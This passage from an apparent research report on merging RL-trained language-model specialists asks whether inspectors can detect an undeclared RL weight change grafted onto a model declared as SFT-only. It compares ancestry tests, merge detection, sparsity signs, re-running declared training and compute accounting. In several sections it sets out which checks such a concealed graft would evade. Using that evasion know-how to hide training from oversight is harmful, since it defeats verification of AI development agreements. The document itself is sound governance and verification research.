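| Specialist for the domain | 50.92 | 77.74 | 78.36 |
| Task arithmetic | 48.54 | 72.86 | 66.89 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 49.30 | 76.50 | 73.92 |
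| RAM | 49.64 | 77.51 | 76.08 |
| RAM+ | 49.04 | 77.45 | 77.57 |

The tool-use gap is so small that the one disputed question would put RAM+ narrowly ahead. Even so, these averages don't support a general claim that merging improves on the specialists. RAM+ kept about 81% of the specialist's gain in coding and 97% in each of the other domains, which supports the claim that one set of weights can hold most of what three separate RL runs taught. That claim matters more for verification than whether merging beats the specialists. Coding lost the most, which fits the heavy overlap between the coding agent's changes and those of the other agents.

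RAM also preserved instruction following. On the more lenient measure of IFEval, it scored 70.6% and the base model 69.2%. A second experiment merged mathematics, search and tool agents trained from the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. RAM scored 67.4% and the base model 69.9%, while TIES scored 58.8%, far below any of the three agents.

A merged model can outperform a specialist when training in other domains teaches related skills. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the merged 4-billion-weight model scored 61.6% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 58.4% for the mathematics specialist. Training on science alone had raised the score from 53.1% to 57.4%, so the merged model had more than one source of mathematical improvement. It gave correct answers more often than the base model, but it did not solve detectably more AIME problems when both models had 32 attempts at each.

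### Merging compared with joint RL

A developer who wants one agent with several skills could also run RL on all the tasks together. Most studies of merged agents can't compare merging with this joint training because they use agents that other people have released. McClendon trained his own models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday digital tasks by operating simulated apps. He trained one Qwen3-8B specialist on tasks of difficulty 1, another on tasks of difficulty 2, and a joint model on both sets.

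He then merged the specialists with TIES and RAM+ and tested every model on 168 new tasks. A task counts as completed only if all of its hidden checks pass. The last column shows the average share of checks passed, which gives partial credit.

| Model | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | All tasks | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15.8% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 6.6% | – |
| Difficulty-1 specialist | 31.6% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 37.9% |
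| Difficulty-2 specialist | 29.8% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 13.7% | 52.3% |
| Joint model | 36.8% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 53.9% |
| TIES merge | 35.1% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 44.6% |
| RAM+ merge | 36.8% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 45.9% |

McClendon found no significant difference in completed tasks among the RL models. The joint model solved 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge failed, and the merge solved 13 that the joint model failed. If each of those 27 tasks were equally likely to go either way, the split would always be at least this uneven, so his test gives p = 1.00.

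This doesn't prove that merging and joint RL are equally good. The two models' results differed on 27 of the 168 tasks, and the test would have detected a difference only if one model had won at least 20 of those, an overall lead of 7.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the joint model's lead is roughly −5.5 to +6.7 points. Joint RL improved on the base model by only 9.5 points, so the data are compatible with a merge that loses most of that gain and also with one that beats joint RL by several points.

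Evidence of equality would require an interval entirely within a margin too small to matter. If the models continued to disagree at the same rate, narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 1,500 tasks. Evidence of equality would also require several training runs, because RL results vary from run to run and McClendon trained each model only once.

On the more sensitive partial-credit scores, the joint model beat both merges (p = 0.005 for RAM+ and 0.001 for TIES), as did the difficulty-2 specialist. McClendon cautions against concluding that merging loses ability, partly because the merges completed slightly more tasks than that specialist. But TIES completed only one more and RAM+ three more, which is well within the noise, so this is a weak reason to discount the partial-credit result. The partial-credit score, the share of checks passed, was also the reward during RL, so the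 merges did worse on the quantity that training had improved.

The two specialists were not very specialised. One solved 18 of the 57 easiest tasks and two of the 48 at difficulty 2, while the other solved 17 and five. Merging two agents that do nearly the same thing is a much easier test than merging a coding agent with a tool-use agent.

McClendon also trained only low-rank adapters (LoRA), with rank 16. This method freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each block, whose product is the change to that block. The product usually changes every weight in the block slightly, so two adapters on the same blocks change nearly all the same weights. RAM then has few changes unique to one agent to protect, and it mostly averages. The tie between RAM+ and TIES therefore can't show whether RAM's rule helps with agents whose full weights were trained.

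The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10. To check whether the adapters explained this, McClendon compared random adapters of the same shape, which had cosines below 0.0001, and two checkpoints from a single run, which had a cosine of about 0.8. The cosine between the specialists also rose during training, from 0.002 after one iteration to 0.103 after nine. So the specialists learned something in common, but not much. Where both had changed a weight, they changed it in the same direction only 51.9% of the time.

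Wu and colleagues found even smaller cosines between specialists with fully trained weights, so LoRA alone does not explain why RL specialists are nearly orthogonal. In a middle layer, the mathematics and science specialists had the highest cosine, at 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger. Every pair that included tool use or instruction following had a cosine within 0.0023 of zero. Wu and colleagues also repeated their merges with LoRA specialists, and the scaled sum averaged only about a point less than with full training.

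Their comparison with joint RL is more informative than McClendon's because it covers five domains and samples 32 answers per question. The table also includes a form of distillation with the five specialists as teachers.

| Model | Instruction following, 4B | Instruction following, 8B | Tool use, 4B | Tool use, 8B | Average of eight tests, 4B | Average of eight tests, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
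| Base | 30.3 | 25.9 | 63.9 | 58.6 | 57.0 | 42.0 |
| Specialist for each domain | 49.0 | 42.8 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 53.8 |
| Merge, α = 0.6 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| Joint RL | 39.8 | 37.9 | 71.3 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 54.6 |
| Distillation from specialists | 47.3 | 42.8 | 72.4 | 62.2 | 63.3 | 53.2 |

Merging scored about a point higher than joint RL with the smaller model and about a point lower with the larger. Training the five specialists took more compute than joint RL, at 5,220 GPU-hours versus 3,042 for the smaller model and 4,670 versus 3,138 for the larger. Merging the trained specialists then took minutes.

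The merges kept 95% and 78% of the specialist's gain in tool use. This is surprising at 4 billion weights, because the merge included 60% of the instruction-following specialist's change, and that specialist had lowered the tool-use score by 9.8 points when tested alone. The merges kept only 57% and 66% of the gain in instruction following. No other domain helped with it, so adding 60% of the change gave roughly 60% of the improvement.

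The tool-use test, BFCL, checks whether the model writes the right function calls. It is narrower than AppWorld, where an agent has to act, see what happened and continue. The strongest evidence that tool skills survive merging therefore comes from the simpler tests.

### Merging in industrial training

Companies have merged RL agents at much larger scale but have published less evidence of how well merging works. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that operates computers, phones and browsers from screenshots and also plays simple games. Its language model is a mixture of experts with 230 billion weights, 23 billion active at a time. The developers started from one SFT checkpoint and ran RL separately for finding information in a browser, general website use, games, and work that combines the screen with other software tools.

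They did this because tasks in these domains differ greatly in length and in the actions available, which made joint RL at full scale unstable and too expensive. They then took a weighted average of the specialists, with shares adding up to 1. In terms of task vectors, this is:

θ(merged) = θ(SFT) + Σ aₖ · τₖ, where Σ aₖ = 1

With four specialists and equal shares, each RL change would enter the merge at a quarter of its strength, so dilution should weaken the merged agent. Yet the report claims that, on tasks needing skills from several domains, the merged agent does almost as well as the best specialist for each. It includes no table of the specialists' scores to support this. Unequal shares, or skills common to several specialists, might explain a good result.

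The developers report that RL raised success on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, from 43.0% to 47.5%, and on AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, from 64.6% to 73.3%. If the final scores belong to the merged agent, a useful amount of RL-trained skill survived averaging, but the scores don't show how much was lost.

A smaller experiment in the same report suggests that merging may miss some benefits of training related skills together. The developers trained one agent to search for information both through the screen alone and with extra software tools. On screen-only tasks, it beat an agent trained only on those tasks, despite having seen half as much screen-only data. They conclude that joint RL produces more transfer between related skills, while merging takes fewer resources.

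*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes another industrial merge, in which developers started three GRPO runs from one SFT checkpoint, for instruction following, function calling and general requests. They merged the instruction-following and function-calling models, then merged the result with the general one. Both merges used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between two sets of weights. Between models this close, the arc is nearly straight, so the result is close to a weighted average. The developers searched for separate mixing proportions for different parts of each layer, and also tried joint GRPO, TIES and a one-step spherical merge.

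Neither company ran a final RL stage to combine the specialists' skills. Weights merged this way carry the effects of several RL runs, and a declared recipe that omitted one of those runs would still be a plausible way to make the model.

### Distillation from specialists

Some laboratories now combine RL specialists by distilling them into a single student model. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that frontier developers commonly train specialists separately and then consolidate them, and gives Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as an example of this distillation. Wu and colleagues cite the technical reports of MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 for the same approach.

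The usual method is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the specialist for that kind of task scores every token. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the specialist would have given it 60%, the logarithm of the specialist's probability divided by the student's is ln 3, or about +1.1, so training makes the token more likely. If the specialist would have given it 5%, the logarithm is about −1.4 and training makes the token less likely. MiMo-V2-Flash also includes a reward for the final outcome.

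The main reason to prefer distillation is that it preserves skills merging weakens. In the 4-billion-weight experiments, distillation kept 91% of the instruction-following gain, while merging kept 57%. For tool use, distillation was 0.6 points better than merging in the smaller model and 1.3 points worse in the larger. On average, distillation did not surpass the specialists, since the student is trained only to match them.

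Distillation also takes more compute than merging. It took 741 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 899 for the larger, on top of training the specialists. Agents with long tasks need more compute, because the student has to carry out each task during training. *Replay, Don't Resample* proposes avoiding this by training on saved records of the specialists' work. Either kind of distillation requires a training run for the final model, whereas merging involves no training beyond that of the models being combined.

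## What a graft does to tests of ancestry and training type

An inspector who has a model's released weights and its declared base can subtract one from the other. The result is the sum of all the training and merging in between. If the developer fine-tuned the base with SFT and then grafted on an RL difference from an undeclared sibling, the sum has two parts:

θ(released) − θ(base) = τ(SFT) + τ(RL)

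The inspector knows only the left side of this equation, so it can't be solved for the two terms on the right. In the three-weight network used earlier, the grafted model differs from the base by (0.3, −0.3, −0.1), the sum of an SFT change of (0.1, −0.3, 0) and a graft of (0.2, 0, −0.1). But a single SFT run with no RL could have moved the weights by the same total. A declaration of "SFT only" therefore always satisfies the equation.

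To reject that declaration, the inspector needs more information about one of the unknowns. Replaying the declared SFT run might provide it. An inspector who has only the weights can test for ancestry, test for merging, look for features typical of RL changes, or compare the model with a suspected donor.

### Independence tests

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ask whether two models began from separate random weights. Their main tests use the order of the neurons, which a fine-tuned model inherits from its base and which unrelated models don't share.

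The procedure pairs each neuron in one model with its best match in the other, then calculates how closely the pairing correlates with the original order. It converts this correlation into a p-value for each layer and combines the p-values across layers. The p-values are exact as long as the training algorithm treats all neurons alike, whatever data the developers used.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on 21 public models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama, which form 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 pairs that share an ancestor. The p-values for these pairs were around 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of what the software could represent, even when one model had been trained from Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens. An inspector could set a threshold so strict that it would almost never flag an unrelated pair, and still catch every related one.

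Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starting weights and compared them at four points in training. The two neuron-matching tests gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, so similar training alone did not make the models look related. Distillation doesn't count as a relationship either, because a student that starts from its own random weights inherits none from its teacher.

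These tests are excellent at detecting whether two models are related, but a graft between siblings doesn't change the answer. Zhu and colleagues count any two models in the same family tree as dependent, so the released model is related to its declared base with or without a graft. It is also related to every sibling, including those that contributed nothing to it. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ can correctly establish descent from the base without showing whether a sibling contributed.

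A more flexible version of the test can compare models with different architectures and locate the layers they share. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B the smaller Llama 3.2 models came from. But it can't reveal a graft between siblings, because every layer of both models descends from the same base. The test would be positive throughout the network with or without the graft.

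### Why the family tree becomes a network

A more ambitious approach reconstructs the relationships among a whole collection of models. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use two properties of the weights. A model's weights tend to be close to those of the model it was directly trained from, and fine-tuning usually reduces the number of extreme weights, which indicates which model came first. Their algorithm looks for the tree that connects all the models with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links that seem to run from a later model to an earlier one.

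In tests on groups of 105 image models, each group containing five trees, the method recovered 94% of the links and their directions when all the models were fully fine-tuned, and 83% when some were fine-tuned with low-rank adapters instead. But the method gives every model except the root of each tree exactly one parent, and a grafted model has more than one.

Suppose the SFT change has length 3, the RL change has length 1, and the two are orthogonal. If the donor's RL started from the base, the four models form a rectangle:

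| Pair of models | Distance |
|---|---|
| Base and recipient | 3 |
| Base and donor | 1 |
| Recipient and released model | 1 |
| Donor and released model | 3 |
| Base and released model | 3.16 |
| Recipient and donor | 3.16 |

All four sides of the rectangle represent real relationships, but a tree connecting four models has only three links. The shortest tree keeps both sides of length 1 and one side of length 3. If it drops the link between the donor and the released model, the donor looks like a sibling that had no part in the release. If it drops the link between the base and the recipient, the SFT history is wrong. The two trees have the same total length, so distance can't be used to choose between them. An inspector who has only the base and the released model sees a single link of length 3.16, which is correct but shows nothing about the other two models.

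If the donor's RL started from its own SFT checkpoint, the graft draws on three models:

θ(released) = θ(recipient) + θ(donor after RL) − θ(donor before RL)

Descent then has to be drawn as a network in which a model can have several parents. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a directed acyclic graph, in which links run from earlier models to later ones and never form a loop. Such a graph can represent a merge like R1T Chimera, which Klagges and colleagues built from two parents.

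They tested their method on three families from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. The table gives the percentage of models that the 2024 tree method and the 2025 network method each assigned correctly.

| Family | Tree method | Network method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.3 | 80.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (images) | 50.5 | 85.1 |

The tree method did much worse here than on the models its developers had trained for testing. The network method's advantage comes partly from information that an undeclared donor would lack. It uses upload dates, because 99.73% of documented parents appeared before their children, but a private checkpoint has no upload date. For merged models, it takes the parents from the model card if they are listed there, because popular merging software usually records them, but an inspector looking for an undeclared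 graft can't rely on the developer's documentation. Horwitz and colleagues describe recovering links to several parents as a largely unexplored problem.

### Detecting a merge and identifying its parents

Merges of unrelated models are easy to recognise. In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of separately pre-trained image models and fine-tuned the results. They identified both parents of every merged model by comparing its weights with the average weights of each candidate family. A blend of two of the base models had cosine similarities of 0.976 and 0.192 with its parents' families and −0.001 with the third family, which served as a negative control.

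Siblings provide no such contrast. *AttnDiff* (2026) proposes a fingerprint based on a model's attention patterns and tests it on a language model made by merging the weights of three others. The merged model's fingerprint had similarities of 0.973, 0.956 and 0.9996 to those of its three parents. An older measure, the cosine between the full weights, was at least 0.9989 for each parent. High scores for every true parent help resolve ownership disputes, but they identify the parents only if uninvolved siblings score lower.

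The cosine between full weights can't separate parents from siblings because the shared base dominates it. Suppose the base has length 100 and two siblings differ from it by changes of length 3, orthogonal to the base and to each other. The cosine between the siblings is then 100²/(100² + 3²), or 0.9991. This is about the same as the scores for the true parents in the merge, although neither sibling contributed anything to the other.

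Subtracting the base removes this problem. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, use the subtraction to estimate how much each candidate parent contributed to a merge. Their program samples weights at the same positions in every model, then finds the mixture of candidates that best reproduces the merged model, with shares that must add up to 1. This constraint lets the program work with differences from a reference model:

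θ(merged) − θ(reference) ≈ Σ βᵢ · [θ(candidate i) − θ(reference)]

If the reference is the shared base, the terms on the right are task vectors. These are usually close to orthogonal, so the regression can separate them.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on three public models. The first was a layer-by-layer blend of two Mistral fine-tunes, and the estimated shares correlated with the published recipe at 0.999 in the attention layers and 0.970 in the feed-forward layers. The second, Monarch-7B, was a DARE and TIES merge of three fine-tunes with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, which the program estimated as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The third was a fine-tuned descendant of Monarch-7B, and the program correctly assigned it to that single parent.

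Estimating the shares was easier than proving that a merge had happened. The program's score is the fraction of the error left by the best single parent that disappears when it allows a mixture. An exact merge scores close to 1. An ordinary fine-tune of one candidate can score about 0.25, because adding an irrelevant second model usually improves the fit slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore set the threshold for reporting a merge at 0.30. The blend of two models passed with 0.78, but Monarch-7B scored only 0.219 and the program labelled it ambiguous. The error rate is still very uncertain, because the test included only two real merges and the program missed one of them.

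Bin Adil and Aamir also tested the part of the program that finds a model's base. It chose the right parent for all 13 models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. But they left out wrong parents from the same family, since those do share ancestry with the model, so the test didn't measure false alarms within a family. The automatic merge warning would also miss merges within a family, because it responds only to models that match two different families.

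In principle, the regression could identify a graft exactly. If RL started from the base and the candidates are the base, recipient and donor, a full-strength graft would have shares of −1, 1 and 1 respectively. But a developer hiding the graft would probably not hand over the recipient. If the inspector has only the base and the donor, and the SFT and RL changes are orthogonal, the best fit gives the donor a share of 1 and the base a share of 0. The released model would then look like a fine-tune of the donor. The inspector would still learn that the donor contributed, but couldn't tell whether the developer grafted the RL change onto an SFT model or ran SFT after the RL.

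The result is misleading if the true parent is not among the candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested a descendant of Monarch-7B with Monarch-7B removed from the candidates, the program gave one of the model's grandparents a share of 0.44. It correctly did not classify the model as a merge, but the share reflected common ancestry rather than how the model was made.

Some developers embed marks in their models to prove ownership. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that how well a mark survives merging depends on its design and can be improved.

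### Signs of RL in the total change

An inspector who can't identify a donor might still hope to recognise RL by the kind of change it makes. The best-known candidate is sparsity, meaning that most weights stay the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15%. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with thousands of steps of GRPO directly from a base model.

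An inspector who has the checkpoints from just before and after the RL run can easily see this difference, but it almost disappears in the combined change from SFT and RL. Suppose SFT leaves 10% of the weights unchanged, RL leaves 80% unchanged, and the two affect weights independently. Apart from rare cancellations, a weight is unchanged in the total only if neither stage changed it, which is true of 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, of the weights. The graft lowers the unchanged share from 10% to 8%, and ordinary SFT runs vary by more than that.

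The overall length of the weight change is no better as a test, because the RL change adds little to it. If an SFT change has length 3 and an orthogonal RL change has length 1, their sum has length 3.16, about 5% more than the SFT change alone. At the ratio of about 30 to 1 that Yuan and colleagues measured, the RL change would add less than 0.06%.

Sparsity isn't a reliable sign of RL, even when the inspector can isolate a single training stage. Mukherjee and colleagues found that sparsity depends mainly on whether the training answers resemble what the model would have written anyway.

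| Training | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|
| SFT on ordinary example answers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.8% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 91.2% |
| Repeated rounds of sampling and SFT (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 69.4% |
| DPO on answers close to the model's own (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.4% |
| DPO on answers unlike the model's own (Zephyr 7B) | 7.7% |

Mukherjee and colleagues classify DPO as RL, but the SFT results alone show the problem. A developer that honestly declares SFT on filtered samples from its own model could produce a change as sparse as one from RL. A sparse total change would therefore rule out most ordinary SFT but would not establish that RL took place.

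### Comparing the total change with a suspected donor

The inspector is much better off with the suspected donor's checkpoints from before and after its RL run, because the inspector can then calculate τ(RL) and check whether the total change contains it. The following calculation illustrates this with invented lengths.

Take the same SFT change of length 3 and orthogonal RL change of length 1. The dot product of the donor's task vector with the total change is 0 from the SFT part and 1 from the RL part. Dividing by the lengths gives the cosine:

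cosine = (0 + 1) / (1 × √(3² + 1²)) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

Two unrelated random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√n. With a billion weights, that is about 0.00003, so a cosine of 0.32 would be roughly 10,000 times the chance level. Even if the SFT change were 30 times as long as the RL change, the cosine would be 0.033, about a thousand times the chance level.

But the results should be compared with those of an innocent developer that ran its own RL on similar tasks, not with chance. Real RL changes can correlate, as with the cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 between McClendon's specialists. They also tend to affect the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran the same training twice with different random seeds, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the data, seed and algorithm all differed, the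 overlap was still more than twice the chance level.

It therefore helps to calculate the donor's apparent strength too. This is the dot product of the donor's vector and the total change, divided by the squared length of the donor's vector. This ratio estimates the scaling factor α in the graft.

| What the total change contains | Cosine with donor | Apparent strength |
|---|---|---|
| SFT of length 3, full graft | 0.32 | 1 |
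| SFT of length 3, half-strength graft | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| SFT of length 3, separate RL run with a cosine of 0.10 to the donor | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| SFT of length 30, full graft | 0.03 | 1 |
| SFT of length 30 with a cosine of 0.03 to the donor, no RL | 0.03 | 0.9 |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same cosine, although only one contains a graft. Their very different apparent strengths separate them. Neither measure works for the last row. The SFT change is nearly orthogonal to the donor's vector, but it is so long that its small overlap looks like a graft at 90% strength. A tester who assumed exact orthogonality would make a false accusation of grafting.

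The threshold therefore has to come from models whose history is known. An inspector could collect siblings that never received the donor's vector, including some with long SFT runs and some with their own RL on similar tasks, and compare each with the donor. The suspected model would have to score well above all of them. Shuffling neurons, as in some independence tests, can't replace these controls because it shows only how unrelated models would score. Even if none of 100 suitable siblings crossed the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

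The inspector also needs the donor's checkpoint from just before RL. Suppose the donor had its own SFT change of length 3, and the inspector can only subtract the common base from the finished donor. If the two models' SFT changes are orthogonal, a full graft now gives a cosine of 0.1 instead of 0.32. If the SFT changes are identical, a released model without any graft would give a cosine of 3/√10, or 0.95, entirely because of the shared SFT.

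A clear match in this test would be strong evidence that the released weights contain the donor's RL change. A low score would be evidence only against a graft from that donor at a strength the test could detect. If the donor is unknown, the inspector has no vector to search for, and a developer that ran the RL on a private sibling model may be the only party with a copy.

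## What records and compute accounts could show that weights cannot

Training also leaves evidence outside the released weights. Developers save intermediate checkpoints, store their training data, and log which jobs ran on which chips. An inspector with access to these records can check whether the declared recipe leads to the released model and whether the developer did any undeclared training.

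### What has to be true for a graft to go unnoticed

Suppose again that a developer declares only SFT, but the released weights also include a weight change produced by RL on an undeclared sibling model. The inspector will miss this only if four assumptions hold.

The transfer requires a sibling model with the same ancestor. One almost certainly exists for any popular open-weight model. Anyone building on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, could use any of the three public RL-trained agents that Yuan and colleagues merged. If the developer pre-trained its own base and never shared it, nobody else can have made a sibling, so any donor must be the developer's own.

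Someone also has to have run RL on the sibling, so records of that run should exist somewhere.

The graft has to keep enough of the skill. Transplants between sibling models have kept most of a reasoning gain, although the experiments that isolate RL are smaller. How much is enough depends on the purpose. Keeping 60% of a skill might be too little for a developer that wants the best agent on the market, but enough to worry an inspector concerned about misuse.

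The last assumption is that nobody re-runs the declared recipe. Inspectors can do more about this assumption than about the others, but even proposals for strict verification often omit re-running. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared workloads.

The scenario is hypothetical. The published grafting experiments include no case of a developer hiding RL from an inspector this way. This is weak evidence about how often it happens, because successful concealment would leave no public record.

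The records an inspector could find depend heavily on who ran the RL. If the developer trained the sibling itself, its own systems once held the RL checkpoints, the sampled answers and the chip-use records. If the developer used a public RL-trained model of the same family, it only had to download two checkpoints and do some arithmetic, so its accounts contain no RL compute.

| Check | Developer trained the sibling | Developer used a public donor |
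|---|---|---|
| Re-running the declared SFT | Can expose the extra weight change | Can expose the extra weight change |
| Accounting for the developer's compute | Can expose the RL run | Finds nothing |
| Register of checkpoints | Can expose the sibling | Can expose the download |
| Comparing weights with known RL models | Needs the private checkpoints | Can identify the donor |
| Tests of agentic skill | Measure the skill, not its origin | Measure the skill, not its origin |

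### Re-running the declared training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that developers keep a transcript of each large training run, containing the settings, the data in order, and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so inspectors would check only a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, they would train from the earlier checkpoint on the declared data and see whether the resulting weights are close to the later one.

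Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch relative to the distance that the weights moved:

error = distance(re-run, reported) / average length of the re-run and reported changes

Suppose, for example, that a developer grafts an orthogonal RL change of length 1 onto an SFT change of length 30, the ratio that Yuan and colleagues found. If the inspector re-runs the whole SFT stage as one segment, the graft produces an error of only 0.03. If the developer saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints along a straight path, each segment has length 3. Re-running only the last segment then gives an error of about 0.32, so closer checkpoints make the same graft much easier to detect.

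If a graft falls in one of 20 segments, an inspector who re-runs two at random has a 10% chance of catching it. Because a graft usually works best as the last step, the inspector should always re-run the segment that ends in the released weights. The inspector also needs to check the starting checkpoint. Comparing it with the public copy is enough if the declared base is public, but if the base is private, the transcript has to go back through pre-training.

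Choi and colleagues also developed tests that need less compute and don't require any re-training. A model fits the text it has just trained on better than similar text it hasn't seen, so each checkpoint should fit the data segment just before it unusually well. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, and then faked some checkpoints by interpolating between two real ones. The faked checkpoints lacked this pattern, and testing 1% of the data was enough to show it. The tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting any segments that the inspector re-runs.

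These tests are less suitable for a graft added to a real SFT checkpoint. The recipient did train on the declared data, and its memorization of that data would probably survive a small extra change. A chart of how far the weights moved in each segment wouldn't help much, since the graft in the example lengthens the last segment by only 5%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect attacks that make small changes to the weights. Re-running the last segment is therefore the more important check for an RL graft.

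If the re-run is accurate enough, it also lets the inspector estimate the undeclared change, which the released weights alone don't allow. Subtracting the re-run model's weights from the released model's leaves that change plus noise. The inspector could add this remainder to the base model and test whether tool use improves, which it shouldn't if the remainder is only noise.

Even two faithful runs of the same training segment end with different weights, because small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic build up. Inspectors can limit this variation by keeping segments short, and can measure it by re-running the same segment several times. They would then treat a reported checkpoint as suspicious only if it lay well outside the spread of the re-runs. Choi and colleagues set their tolerance in a similar way, and could detect a segment in which 5% of the training data came from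 an undeclared source. It isn't clear that inspectors could be as precise with an RL change in a model thousands of times larger.

A verifier could also compare behaviour, which doesn't require the re-run's weights to match the released model's. Suppose several re-runs of the declared SFT scored about 22% on ToolBench and the released model scored 32%, the same gap that the PaST graft produced. The declared recipe would be missing something, though the gap wouldn't prove that the missing part was RL.

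Re-running is much harder when the declared recipe includes RL. To stop a developer from inventing data afterwards that fits the weights, Choi and colleagues calculate the data order from a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The dataset must therefore exist before training, but in RL the model generates its training data during the run. Choi and colleagues exclude RL from their protocol for this reason, and Shavit leaves the same problem open. Inspectors can still test an SFT-only declaration, but the problem affects a developer that honestly declares a short RL run and is suspected of a longer one, even though Shavit says inspectors should be able to check the share of steps trained by RL.

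Another objection is that the transcript would reveal a company's secret data, code and weights. Shavit proposes that the developer first hand over only hashes of the files, and later load the files themselves into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector would learn whether the files match the hashes and whether the tests passed, without seeing the files. The cluster needs hardware that can reproduce the original training, which may be difficult if the developer uses specialised chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead repeat a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, until the pieces are small enough for the inspector to re-run.

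### Accounting for compute

A successful re-run shows that the declared training could have produced the released model. It doesn't show that the developer trained nothing else, as Shavit points out about companies that publish transcripts voluntarily. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) separates the aim of compliance, meaning that the declared work follows the rules, from that of comprehensiveness, meaning that the developer declared all its work. A developer that trains a sibling without declaring it fails to meet the second aim.

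Shavit's design deals with this by having each chip, at random times, save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and record a hash of it. An inspector who later examined the chip would ask the developer for a training transcript that explains the saved weights. Weights saved during RL on a hidden sibling would match no declared run. Developers would have to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because an inspector can't tell from a fragment of weights alone how long the run was.

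RL runs that use little compute are a serious problem for any scheme that inspects only a sample of chips. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. An owner of 100,000 chips would need 771 inspections a year for runs of about 10²⁵ operations, and 24,300 for runs the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³. He estimates that training GPT-3 would take 3,640 days on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. One of the specialists that Wu and colleagues trained from a 4-billion-weight model took about 44 GPU-days, less than an eightieth of that. If the chips are comparable, catching a run that small would take about 2 million inspections a year by the same formula, or 20 for every chip.

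RL on very large models is easier to find. NVIDIA's RL run on Ultra took about 5,800 GPU-days, more than the estimate for GPT-3. For smaller models, inspectors would need to collect logs from every chip. Shavit notes that chips could send these automatically, but an owner with unlimited physical access could tamper with them, so some inspections would still be necessary.

Many current proposals don't target runs this small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to show that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and uses the amount of pre-training compute as a proxy for danger. A developer could comply with a limit on pre-training compute and still run RL on a sibling model.

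Physical measurements could help inspectors notice undeclared training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip and separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, testing their classifier on models it had not encountered before. These categories don't separate SFT from RL, and an RL run spends much of its time generating answers, so parts of it may look like inference.

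In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), all three detection rules misclassified five non-training loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. The rules detected real asynchronous training in 59%, 47% and 100% of cases respectively. A match shows that the chips worked in a pattern typical of training, but not that anyone trained a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses monitoring already built into the chips and tests its classifier against operators who try to fool it.

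An alarm of this kind is a reason to look at the records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends investigating suspicious findings before any enforcement. It gives a low effectiveness rating to one simple check, which compares the declared use of compute with the owner's line of business. That check would be especially weak here, since AI companies are expected to train models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification and includes appendices on compute accounting and on handling ambiguous findings.

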